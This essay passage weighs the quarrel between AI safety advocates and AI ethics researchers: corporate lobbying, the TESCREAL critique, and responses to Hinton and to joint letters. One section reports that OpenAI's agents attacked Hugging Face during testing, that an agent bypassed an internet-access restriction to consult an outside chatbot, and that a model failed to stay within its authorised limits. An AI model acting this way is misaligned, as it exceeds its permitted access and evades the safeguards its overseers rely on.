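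OpenAI clearly asked for regulation in public while resisting some of it in private, but its lobbying does not show that talk of extinction helped. OpenAI sent its paper eight months before the extinction statement, and argued that its systems were useful and its precautions good. Chander herself said the company had used the benefits of AI to hide its financial interest. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same result, so it is also unclear how much OpenAI's paper contributed. Some safety advocates opposed the companies' position. The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems, as did the AI Now Institute, which organised a statement in April 2023 that Gebru and Hanna signed.

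In October 2023 Politico reported a different route to influence, in which Open Philanthropy, a longtermist grant-maker, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Each of Schumer's three chief allies on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security. This was legal because a 1970 law allows non-profit organisations to pay people who work in government.

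Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict companies now. They had reason to worry about conflicts of interest, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic. But by Lazzaro's account, the five biggest technology companies together paid almost $69 million for federal lobbying in 2022, enough to fund many fellows.

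The salaries and connections don't show what the fellows did. If they were working to benefit the companies, we would expect their employers to drop bills on present harms or write rules that the companies liked. Blumenthal's licensing plan, published with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, also proposed letting people sue AI companies for the harm their products cause. That is the opposite of what we would expect if the aim were postponement, although this is only one senator's plan and it never became law. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm then sponsored the California bill that OpenAI opposed.

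### Can a profitable warning be sincere?

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" to describe alliances between people who believe in a law and people who make money from it. The phrase refers to American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they closed their legal competitors for a day. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and certain chief executives as the bootleggers.

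A bootlegger may profit from a ban on Sunday liquor sales that a Baptist supports, but that profit isn't evidence of whether the Baptist is sincere or whether drinking on Sundays is harmful. One person can also hold a sincere belief and profit from it. Altman wrote in early 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He can't have invented the fear to sell ChatGPT, though he may have found it useful later. He went on to build what he said he feared, and people doubt him more for that than for any profit.

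Bender and Hanna are not quite consistent about motive. They write that people who sell AI sometimes seem to believe their own marketing, but that "what really matters is that they can sell it that way". On this view a sincere warning does as much harm as a cynical one. Yet they also call AI a con and its sellers con men, and a con man has to know that he is lying. They would lose little by dropping the accusation of lying, because if talk of extinction misleads regulators, Bender and Hanna should resist it whether or not Altman really fears extinction.

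Motive matters more when we have to take somebody's word. If a company says that its unreleased model is alarmingly capable, and nobody else can test it, the company's interest in impressing investors is a good reason to wait for better evidence. The same suspicion is less useful against Geoffrey Hinton, who profited from AI when Google bought his three-man company for $44 million in 2012, but left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. Motive is irrelevant when anyone can check the argument, because a dangerous behaviour that an outside laboratory can reproduce is real regardless of who profits from the news.

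### OpenAI's pauses and promises in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI went beyond warnings and halted some of its own work. After it found that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, it suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in another run got past a restriction on internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and running of its most capable models where tools were involved, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). A few days later, Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new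 AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions do not look much like advertising. OpenAI can't sell a model it withholds, and the reported reason for withholding this one was disobedience, which no customer wants. When it withheld GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI had no large business to lose. A critic could reply that it still had other models to sell in 2026 and that a reputation for caution is worth having. Gebru had already called its announcement of the Hugging Face incident a masterclass in marketing. But a company whose agents have just broken into somebody else's computers also has clear legal reasons to stop, and these would explain the pauses even if publicity played no part. Acting to avoid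 a lawsuit is self-interested too, but it is what the ethics researchers have always wanted liability to make companies do.

OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (September 2026), fits the licensing theory better. Binding rules could burden smaller competitors, depending on where Congress set the threshold. The call is consistent with OpenAI's position in 2024, when it opposed California's bill and said that Washington should make the rules. National rules could be stricter than California's, or they could replace California's with something weaker. OpenAI's sincerity will be easier to judge once it has to support or oppose a particular bill that includes penalties.

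Three weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is not a law and binds nobody, so it does not shut out rivals. It looks more like postponement, since its title refers to future machines and it gives no new right to sue to a person whom a present machine has wrongly identified as a thief.

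In Scientific American, Hanna and Bender had complained about a similar scene from the summer of 2023, when executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments. Hanna and Bender called these "toothless", and the word also suits the accord, because a company that signed can ignore its auditor without breaking the law. But OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules that same month, and Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, so the president's dislike of regulation may explain the accord's weakness better than the companies' talk of danger does.

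## What does the TESCREAL critique claim, and how well does it stand up?

Sam Altman went on to build the kind of machine he had said he feared. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attribute such behaviour to the beliefs of people in the industry as well as their earnings. They argue that the people who promise a paradise built by AI and the people who warn that AI will kill everyone hold almost the same creed. They call this creed TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all") and trace it to eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

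### Seven movements in one acronym

The letters stand for seven movements:

1. Transhumanists want to use technology to free people from ordinary human limits, for example by making us far more intelligent or letting us live indefinitely.
2. Extropians, whom Max More brought together around 1990, formed the first organised movement of modern transhumanists.
3. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself so quickly that it soon leaves human intelligence far behind, an event they call the Singularity.
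4. Cosmists, at least the modern ones who follow the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want our descendants to settle space and re-engineer the universe.
5. Rationalists, in this sense of the word, belong to a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to help people reason and decide better.
6. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can.
7. Longtermists give priority to the long-run future.

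Gebru began the project in late 2022, when she approached Torres, a former longtermist, about writing on eugenic thinking in the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public conversation, the two recall that their drafts had become unreadable because every time they mentioned Nick Bostrom, they had to remind readers that he was a transhumanist who had taken part in Extropianism, anticipated the Singularity, knew Goertzel well, had close ties to the Rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism.

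The word "TESCREAL" spread well before the argument for it. In the first half of 2023, Gebru used it often on social media, and Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* presented it to readers of the Washington Spectator as a key to understanding Silicon Valley's turn to the political right. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) gave a popular account on 15 June and mentioned that Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. Gebru and Torres did not publish their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, until April 2024, in the online journal First Monday, when people had already been quarrelling about the word for a year.

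### The argument in four steps

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The seven movements share people, institutions and ideas.
2. Their ideal of an enhanced humanity descends from the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and many of the eugenicists' prejudices persist.
3. This ideal motivates much of the race to build AGI.
4. The builders use the language of safety to evade accountability for the harm their systems do.

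DAIR, Gebru's institute, lists the prejudices as racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, its web page about the paper. The harm the page mentions is that AI systems hurt marginalised groups and concentrate power.

The second step draws on the history of eugenics, which Francis Galton named in 1883. According to Seen & Unseen, he wanted to replace "inefficient human stock" with better strains. Torres distinguishes two waves of eugenics. In the first, eugenicists tried to change whole populations over generations by getting people with traits they admired to have more children and other people to have fewer. They often used force, and California alone sterilised about 20,000 people. The second wave began in the 1970s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter a person's traits directly. Transhumanism links the two waves. The biologist Julian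 Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society and soon became its president. People like him wondered why, if they could breed the best possible human beings, they should stop at human beings.

The TESCREAL critique puts people who promise utopia in the same movement as people who warn of extinction. Torres defends this in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* by comparing Yudkowsky with Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist who posts as Beff Jezos. Verdon wants to build a superintelligence as soon as possible and doesn't mind if it replaces us, provided it is conscious and spreads through the universe. Yudkowsky wants to shut down all such projects now, but on Torres's account he would like to build a superintelligence later, once somebody knows how to give it human values, so that people like him can become digital beings and settle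 the galaxies. Torres therefore sees the two men as "identical twins" whose one significant difference is about whose values the machine should have. Demos (2026), in *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, still pairs the two groups this way, writing of a "boomer-doomer dialectic".

The history of the term "existential risk" gives Torres some support. Bostrom's first paper on the subject defined such risks partly in transhumanist terms. Under that definition, everyone could survive in comfort and humanity would still suffer an existential catastrophe if it never became posthuman. An ethics researcher who signs a statement against existential risk may not know that she has also agreed to prevent that outcome.

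### Do the seven belong together?

The personal connections are real, and the people involved are an important part of the history of today's AI companies. Yudkowsky hired Goertzel at his Singularity Institute. Goertzel popularised the term "AGI", which he got from Shane Legg, a former employee who went on to co-found DeepMind. Yudkowsky also founded the Singularity Summit with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, who provided some of DeepMind's first funding. Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

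The sociologist James Hughes and the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh objected early, in their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, that critics had made a single conspiracy out of people with opposed politics. Hughes himself is an example. He is a transhumanist who argued in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) for a welfare state that would make enhancement available to everybody, while Torres describes the core of the TESCREAL bundle as libertarian. Torres replies that Hughes and Sennesh wrote before there was a paper to read and relied on a few social media posts. That is a fair defense, though it means Gebru and Torres had labeled other people before explaining the label. Hughes and Sennesh have not changed their minds since the paper came out, and they were still discussing what was wrong with the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

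In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), Ozy Brennan concedes more to the critique. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether to build advanced AI, but both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will become strange very quickly, and that intelligence descended from ours should spread among the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would find it useful to have a name for what the two parties share, such as elections and the right to criticise rulers, and a newcomer to Silicon Valley may likewise need a name for beliefs that the locals take for granted. But Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs held by everyone who takes part in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism.

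Gebru seems to agree with part of this. In the conversation that Truthdig published, she said that the "real" part of the acronym, meaning Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism, "does not have to be transhumanist". She saw a utilitarian habit of maximising some quantity in all seven ideologies. Torres, by contrast, would call someone a TESCREAList only if they want to create a posthuman species, and accepts that Gebru may see it differently. A donor who gives a tenth of her salary for malaria nets because she has calculated that they save the most lives fits Gebru's description but not Torres's.

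Torres's test is clearer, but if wanting posthumans is a condition of membership, the members share a posthuman vision by definition. We learn nothing about the seven movements until somebody counts how many of their followers pass. Torres says that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A reader who commented on the essay guessed 5 to 10 per cent of the adults there, and under 20 per cent even of those who work for technology companies. Neither cites a survey. In an interview with Torres, Sirius, a longtime associate of the transhumanists, also wondered whether many people believed the whole bundle, and planned to ask his readers.

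Critics have applied the label more freely than Torres's test allows. People of Color in Tech quotes a tweet in which Gebru said that Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the bundle, because he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Bengio made his name in university research on neural networks, and fearing a rogue AI doesn't imply wanting to become an AI. A citation is also poor evidence of allegiance. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter cited Gebru's own paper, and nobody took that to mean the institute had sided with DAIR. An earlier version of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* described a $665 million gift to the institute as a "TESCREAL donation", though the institute funds campaigns that aim, among other things, to stop the race that TESCREALists supposedly want to win.

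Torres attributes the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists to the "narcissism of small differences", the tendency of similar people to exaggerate what divides them. The two camps do imagine similar futures for the galaxy in a million years, but Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree about whether a company should be allowed to train a larger model next year, which is what a senator voting on a moratorium has to decide.

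### Does it matter where an idea comes from?

Huxley's career shows that transhumanism grew partly out of eugenics, but this does not make it wrong. Galton also invented the statistical idea of correlation, and Karl Pearson, who held a chair of eugenics in London, developed it into the measure researchers use today. DAIR's own page recommends an article about how eugenics shaped statistics. Researchers still use Pearson's methods to audit algorithms for racial bias, and the methods' origins do not make the results less reliable.

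Anyone can use this method. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to Gebru and Torres and traces their talk of secular religion to Christian arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about progress and the end of the world. Even if the post is right about this, the theologians who made those arguments may have been right to distrust people who promise heaven on earth.

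Gebru and Torres have a good reply, since they do not rely on ancestry alone. They also say that the attitudes persist among living people and in institutions with money and influence. Some of their evidence is hard to dismiss. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur; he apologised in January 2023. Torres adds that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, who is notorious for his claims about race and intelligence. Torres also mentions Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired many effective altruists. Singer argued in the 1980s book *Should the Baby Live?* that parents might sometimes be allowed to end the life of a severely disabled newborn.

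These cases are not all alike. Singer's argument was about suffering and what a newborn can want, not about improving the human stock. But a disabled reader may find little comfort in that distinction, since she has still read that her parents might have been entitled to have her killed. Bostrom's case is more directly relevant because he later gave longtermists much of their vocabulary.

It is harder to say how common such attitudes are. Torres told the Truthdig audience that once you start looking for them, "they show up everywhere". But a search of thirty years of emails and blog posts from any large group would probably find some, and Torres offers no comparison with other groups, such as economists or the staff of other technology companies. The evidence shows that some founders held or tolerated ugly views, but not that a young engineer who works on alignment is likely to share them.

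Another question is whether transhumanism repeats what was wrong with eugenics. Most people condemn the eugenicists for using force and for ranking human beings by worth. A transhumanist who wants anybody to be free to take or refuse an anti-ageing drug avoids the first fault. The second is harder to avoid, because anyone trying to make better people has to decide what "better" means. Torres also argues that a programme of voluntary enhancement would restrict freedom in practice. If most parents chose taller and cleverer children, others might come under pressure to do the same. That is a serious worry about genetic selection, but it has less to do with language models.

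Defenders of longtermism have tried to separate it from Bostrom. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, another forum post, grants that many criticisms of him "strike true" but says that newer versions, above all Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, avoid them. Torres points out that before Ord helped to found Effective Altruism, he had co-written a defence of transhumanism with Bostrom and worked at Bostrom's institute. So Ord's version is less separate from Bostrom than the post suggests. But if Ord has since found better arguments, they deserve their own answer, regardless of his past work with Bostrom.

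### What drives the race to AGI?

Torres's case is stronger here, at least about how the race began. Besides the founding of DeepMind, Torres mentions that Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an early effective altruist who became interested in AI because of Kurzweil and Yudkowsky, and that Elon Musk called longtermism a close match for his philosophy. Other writers have reached similar conclusions. The astrophysicist Adam Becker describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among investors and executives, and according to Torres he did so before he came across the TESCREAL work. Thomas (2025), in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, finds that the technology industry and the American government have adopted a view of technology as an escape from political conflict.

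Torres also makes the stronger claim that a full explanation of how the race started and why it continues must include all seven movements. The goal of the race is older than most of them. In 1955, more than thirty years before More organised the Extropians, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Gebru might answer that the field had eugenic undertones from the start, and she mentions writers who have traced them to McCarthy and others who coined the term "AI". If they are right, the link to eugenics is older than the TESCREAL movements, and the acronym is less necessary for explaining it.

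A company may also continue for different reasons than its founder had for starting it, so the TESCREAL bundle explains the founding of DeepMind in 2010 better than it explains the building of a data centre in 2026. A Microsoft shareholder can want a return without having any opinion about a digital utopia. Brennan notes that many people who work on AI have never heard of these ideologies, and Globaia, which published a sympathetic guide to the paper, concedes this too. If every executive stopped believing in the Singularity, most would still have customers to serve and competitors to beat. The ideology may matter most at the top, since a chief executive who thinks the fate of the universe depends on his getting there first might take a risk that an ordinary businessman would refuse.

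### Safety that nobody can test

Gebru and Torres's best argument against AGI concerns safety testing and has little to do with eugenics. They write in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods but cannot properly test an undefined system for safety. An engineer testing a lift, for example, knows how many passengers it has to carry and can overload it to see what happens. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work". That definition doesn't specify which tasks and conditions to test. A company that promises a safe AGI is therefore making a promise that nobody can check, and the promise may win it trust while its present products do harm.

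Gebru and Torres recommend that researchers stop pursuing AGI and build systems with a limited, well-defined purpose (Jaiswal 2025, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute). A program that reads mammograms is one example. A hospital could compare its results with the diagnoses of experienced radiologists and check whether it is less accurate for some groups of women.

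Testers can look for particular dangers, such as the ability to hack, even in a general system. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them for that ability, which somewhat supports Gebru and Torres's argument.

The argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* also supports the people the paper criticises. Yudkowsky wants to stop the development of superintelligence because nobody knows how to make it safe. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that we should refuse to build AGI and instead develop powerful tools under human control. He and Gebru would disagree about the reasons, but his proposal is very close to the one in *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

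The charge that talk of safety helps companies evade accountability fits some companies, but it fits campaigners less well. Safety campaigners were among the sponsors of the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024. Whatever they hoped for in the distant future, they used safety arguments to try to make companies answerable in court.

### Fear of extinction without the seven

The argument for worrying about extinction is based on the power and goals of a future machine, and it doesn't depend on claims about posthumans, other galaxies or the unborn. Alan Turing and the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised concerns about such machines decades before Yudkowsky's movement existed. Turing said in 1951 that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage, and Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure of the purpose we put into a machine we cannot easily stop.

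Brennan defines "singularitarianism" as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. This definition includes people who fear that such a machine will arrive soon, as well as those who want it. Torres's version of the critique is about people who look forward to a posthuman future, so it does not apply to someone who expects a superintelligence and wants to prevent it.

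Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL paper, seems to fear disaster from technology without sharing the TESCREALists' hopes. Brennan quotes Torres as writing that, if advanced technologies continue to develop at the present rate, a global catastrophe is "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if", and says that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

Nobody can learn how likely a machine is to escape control by reading about Huxley or Bostrom's emails. For that one has to look at the machines. The critique is more useful for a different question, which is how much people should give up to reduce the risk. In a paper of 2013, Bostrom assumed that at least ten million billion (10¹⁶) people could live in the future if we avoid extinction. Reducing the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth

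10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives, or a hundred million. By this arithmetic a tiny and unverifiable change in the odds outweighs every wrongful arrest and unpaid wage that ethics researchers have ever documented. Gebru remembers hearing something similar more than ten years before the Truthdig event, from a person who had been to an Effective Altruism conference. Torres asks what would be "off the table" for someone who believes that the end is paradise.

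Brennan replies that hardly anybody lives this way. Philosophers mostly treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to solve. People who devote their careers to AI risk think the danger is large and near, so their case doesn't depend on trillions of future people. Large donors in the movement divide their money between present and future people, and Torres mostly accuses the movement of things every social movement does, such as raising funds, advising governments and being polite to journalists. This is a fair description of most effective altruists. But Brennan is too quick to dismiss Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud, as the sort of bad person any large movement will contain. Bankman-Fried was influential, and he took the arithmetic seriously. In 2022 he told Tyler Cowen that, on certain assumptions, he would accept a bet with a 51 per cent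 chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing the first, and would keep accepting it.

Brennan also argues that Torres's real objection is to technology. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies in intensive care. This is a good question for Torres, but it doesn't apply to Gebru, who says that she just wants to get on with building things. Brennan admits in a footnote to writing mostly about Torres.

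### Can anyone accept a bridging gesture from a TESCREAList?

If Gebru and Torres are right, the charge of co-optation becomes much harder to answer. An ethics researcher could normally assume that a safety advocate who cites her work on bias also wants less bias and disagrees with her only about priorities. But Gebru and Torres argue that the advocate's ideal future comes from the same tradition as the bias. Citing her would then be worse than careless, because it would use her reputation to support a project that her work opposes. Consulting her could not fix that, and she would have no reason to take any joint letter at face value.

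This argument is only as strong as the evidence about the person making the gesture. It may hold for someone who has written that humans should make way for digital successors, but it is unfair to a campaigner whose only connection with the TESCREAL bundle is having read Bostrom. It is also dangerous as a general rule, because researchers who treat every friendly act as a disguise cannot find out that they are wrong.

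Allies also don't need to share the same ideal future. A Catholic bishop and an atheist doctor can campaign together against the death penalty even though they disagree about the afterlife. But allies do need to know where their agreement ends. Suppose Yudkowsky and a union of illustrators both ask for a ban on training larger models. The illustrators want it because companies took their pictures without paying. Yudkowsky, on Torres's account, would want the ban lifted once somebody had solved alignment, and the illustrators would then be campaigning alone against him. They might still be wise to accept his help, but they should first get a clause about payment into the bill.

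## How did ethics researchers receive gestures toward bias and labour harms?

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-page list of policies that others had already proposed, and noted that one of them could keep companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying the people who made it, such as illustrators. Safety advocates made several similar gestures over the next two years. However, some of the angriest replies that ethics researchers wrote in that period were responding to an insult rather than to one of these gestures.

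### A list of other people's policies

The Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* names three policies. The first is legal liability for harm AI causes. The second is closer regulation of how companies develop general-purpose models, including the data they choose. For both, the center quoted a policy brief by the AI Now Institute, which argued that a large developer should not be able to use a standard disclaimer to pass all responsibility to the smaller firms that build on its model. The third, taken from the European Union's draft AI Act, is human oversight that would let a person override a harmful automated decision.

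The center gave two justifications for each policy. Rules on training data, for instance, might reduce bias and also prevent "goal misspecification", in which developers accidentally train a system to pursue a goal they didn't intend. The center added that such rules would slow down research on more capable models, which it thought was moving dangerously fast. The sentences it quoted from AI Now are about accountability and don't mention slowing anything down.

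Still, the center credited AI Now by name and quoted it in support of policies that AI Now wanted. The Future of Life Institute had been less careful in its pause letter, which cited "Stochastic Parrots" for a claim the paper's authors rejected. The center was also frank about its motive, writing that agreement between the two fields would make the policies easier to enact. It did not mention having talked to AI Now first.

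### An appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum

Gideon Futerman offered the ethicists much more. His field was solar geoengineering, which aims to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and he said he was no expert on AI governance. On 16 March 2023, twelve days before the pause letter came out, he posted *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023) on the Effective Altruism Forum under his user name.

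Futerman argued that it makes little political difference whether a language model is a stochastic parrot or nearly superintelligent, because either way a few companies are imposing risks on everyone else without oversight. He told his fellow safety advocates that the ethicists had been right about this cause of the danger, even if they underestimated how bad the danger could get. He wanted the two camps to stop mocking each other and campaign together to restrict the companies, through measures such as limits on computing power, competition law, liability and support for copyright lawsuits. He thought safety advocates could also offer the ethicists a sense of urgency and some useful techniques, such as training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which had already made chatbots behave better.

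David Mathers, a member of the forum, objected that the models' capabilities do matter. If the models are weak, they may do more good than harm, just as wind farms may be worth building even though they harm wildlife. Futerman replied that he was writing for people who already thought the risks too high. That is a fair answer, but it makes the coalition smaller than he hoped, because a researcher who wants a biased hiring program repaired may not want to halt AI research in general.

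Mathers also suspected that many ethicists disliked AI because they associated it with a certain kind of masculinity. He was about as unflattering to the safety side, which he thought was hoping for paradise and immortality, and conceded that he might be too cynical. But an ethics researcher who visited the forum to see whether she was welcome would have found this exchange just below the invitation.

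Futerman said that conversations with two people had inspired much of the essay. One was Seth Lazar, a philosopher who later co-wrote a sceptical reply to the extinction statement, though talking to Futerman doesn't mean that he endorsed the plan. Futerman made his appeal on a forum that few ethics researchers had any reason to read, so a lack of replies there would be weak evidence of what they thought of it.

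### A licence that depends on fairness

On 25 October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice (later Encode), a movement of nearly 900 young people, wrote to Chuck Schumer and seven other members of Congress. In their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, they rejected what they called a "false choice" between documented present harms and possible future catastrophes. They named bias, disinformation, damage to democracy and lost jobs among the present harms.

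They asked for federal licences similar to those Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. The licences would cover general-purpose models and risky uses of narrow ones, such as a program that only scores loan applications. Independent evaluators would look for discrimination and manipulation as well as loss of control and help with making weapons. A developer would have to show that an advanced system was fair and safe, and that its benefits outweighed its risks, before releasing it.

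Unlike the six-month pause, a regulator with these powers could have kept a biased model off the market. The groups offered less on labour. They mentioned people who might lose their jobs but proposed nothing for them, and did not mention the people who label data.

They also asked Congress to give civil society, academics and the public a larger part in making policy and to stop industry from dominating the discussion. Eight days earlier, 87 human rights and civil rights organisations had made a similar request. According to Human Rights Watch's *US: Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023), they wanted lawmakers to consult the communities that AI affects and to put its current impacts at the centre of any law. Their letter came too early to be a reply to the joint letter, but it gives some idea of the terms such organisations wanted. Encode Justice and the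 Future of Life Institute agreed with them about who should be consulted, but wanted the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models instead of putting current impacts at the centre.

### What civil society asked of the summit

The British government held the AI Safety Summit a week later, so it was not strictly a gesture by safety advocates, but it took up their cause. It also made some room for the ethicists' concerns by devoting one of its four roundtables on risk to democracy, rights and fairness.

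The AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were among those who responded with a joint statement. In *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, they said governments had to bring in a wider range of people, especially from outside rich countries. They warned that treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts on risk would concentrate power further and lead to unsuitable rules.

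These groups objected to the choice of experts and didn't ask governments to stop holding such talks. A later summit could have met their demand by inviting different people and letting them help set the agenda. The Future of Life Institute had just told Congress much the same thing about industry.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. By the institute's count, more than 134,000 people have signed. The October date comes from *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online guide. The institute's own list of letters gives 22 September, but it also dates the pause letter six days too early.

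"Stochastic Parrots" had called for the people AI affects most to have a say. The condition about public support only partly meets that call, because a majority can approve a system that harms a minority. The demand itself doesn't mention bias or pay, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many signatories study present harms.

In March 2026, the institute used language closer to the ethicists' in its Pro-Human AI Declaration. In the summary, it objects to replacing people in more and more roles and to concentrating power in unaccountable institutions.

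### "Existentially serious"

Geoffrey Hinton damaged relations between the two camps in early May 2023, just after he left Google, when CNN asked him about Timnit Gebru's criticism of the company. In his answer, printed in West Hawaii Today (2023), he said that Gebru and her colleagues had "rather different concerns" from his, that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, and that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than us and taking over.

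Hinton's remark about leaving first was unfortunate, since Gebru had criticised Google's technology while she worked there and had lost her job. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, Whittaker said that speaking up after leaving may be easier but is less effective. She had helped organise Google's staff against a military contract and says the company forced her out in 2019, though Google says she chose to go. She said she had not seen Hinton at any of the protests and that he had not supported the women who took risks later. When he called the women's concerns less existential, she took him to mean that those harms were not existential to a man with millions of dollars.

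Margaret Mitchell was also upset that Hinton had not used his position at Google to speak out, especially after Gebru's departure (O'Brien, 2023, *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*). She called it a privilege that he could skip over discrimination, hate speech and nonconsensual pornography to worry about "something farther off".

On 8 May sixteen women and non-binary people, including Gebru and Safiya Noble, who wrote *Algorithms of Oppression*, replied collectively in Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023). The sixteen also included people from digital rights groups working on Africa and Myanmar, and a journalist who had founded a group that monitors internet freedom in Azerbaijan. They rejected "the premise that only wealthy white men get to decide" what counts as an existential threat. They wrote that the risk is already existential for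 refugees who lose the right to asylum because of racism in border control. They asked journalists and policymakers to consult them and the communities that AI harms most.

Hinton used "existential" to describe a threat to everyone, while the letter's sixteen signatories used it to describe a threat to particular people. In Hinton's sense the comparison is almost trivial, because the death of everyone is plainly worse than discrimination against some. Neither his answer nor the letter addresses how likely extinction is. The signatories also had a complaint that doesn't depend on the meaning of the word. They had warned about AI for years and suffered some harm for it, yet reporters and officials were rushing to consult a man who had said little while he worked at Google.

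Hinton gave a better answer that August. He told Rolling Stone that he had not dealt with Gebru at Google, and that he had not commented on her dismissal because colleagues he trusted disagreed about it. According to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023), he still thought that a takeover by smarter machines was the more serious threat, but he said that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently", which he could have said in May without giving up any of his beliefs.

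In the same article, Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's ethics team, said that people who fear extinction tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so they think the world's biggest problem is whether AI could set off a nuclear weapon. Such advantages may explain why some of them overlook bias, but they have no bearing on whether a machine could start a war. Bristow and colleagues found people on the safety side dismissing the ethicists' concerns as "pet issues" and gloating about their own press coverage, and ethicists calling the fear of extinction a fetish.

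### Rejection, conditions and silence

Whittaker, Mitchell and the sixteen signatories explicitly rejected Hinton's ranking, or his neglect of their subject. He had not offered to work with them on liability, so they were not refusing to do so. The groups that responded to the summit are best described as setting conditions. An ethics researcher could, for example, refuse to sign a statement about extinction and then testify for a liability law that the Center for AI Safety also supports, without being inconsistent.

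Silence is harder to interpret. A researcher who doesn't comment on an open letter may dislike it, approve of it but see no need to say so, lack the time, or work for a company that discourages public statements. Similarly, AI Now can't be expected to respond to everyone who quotes its briefs.

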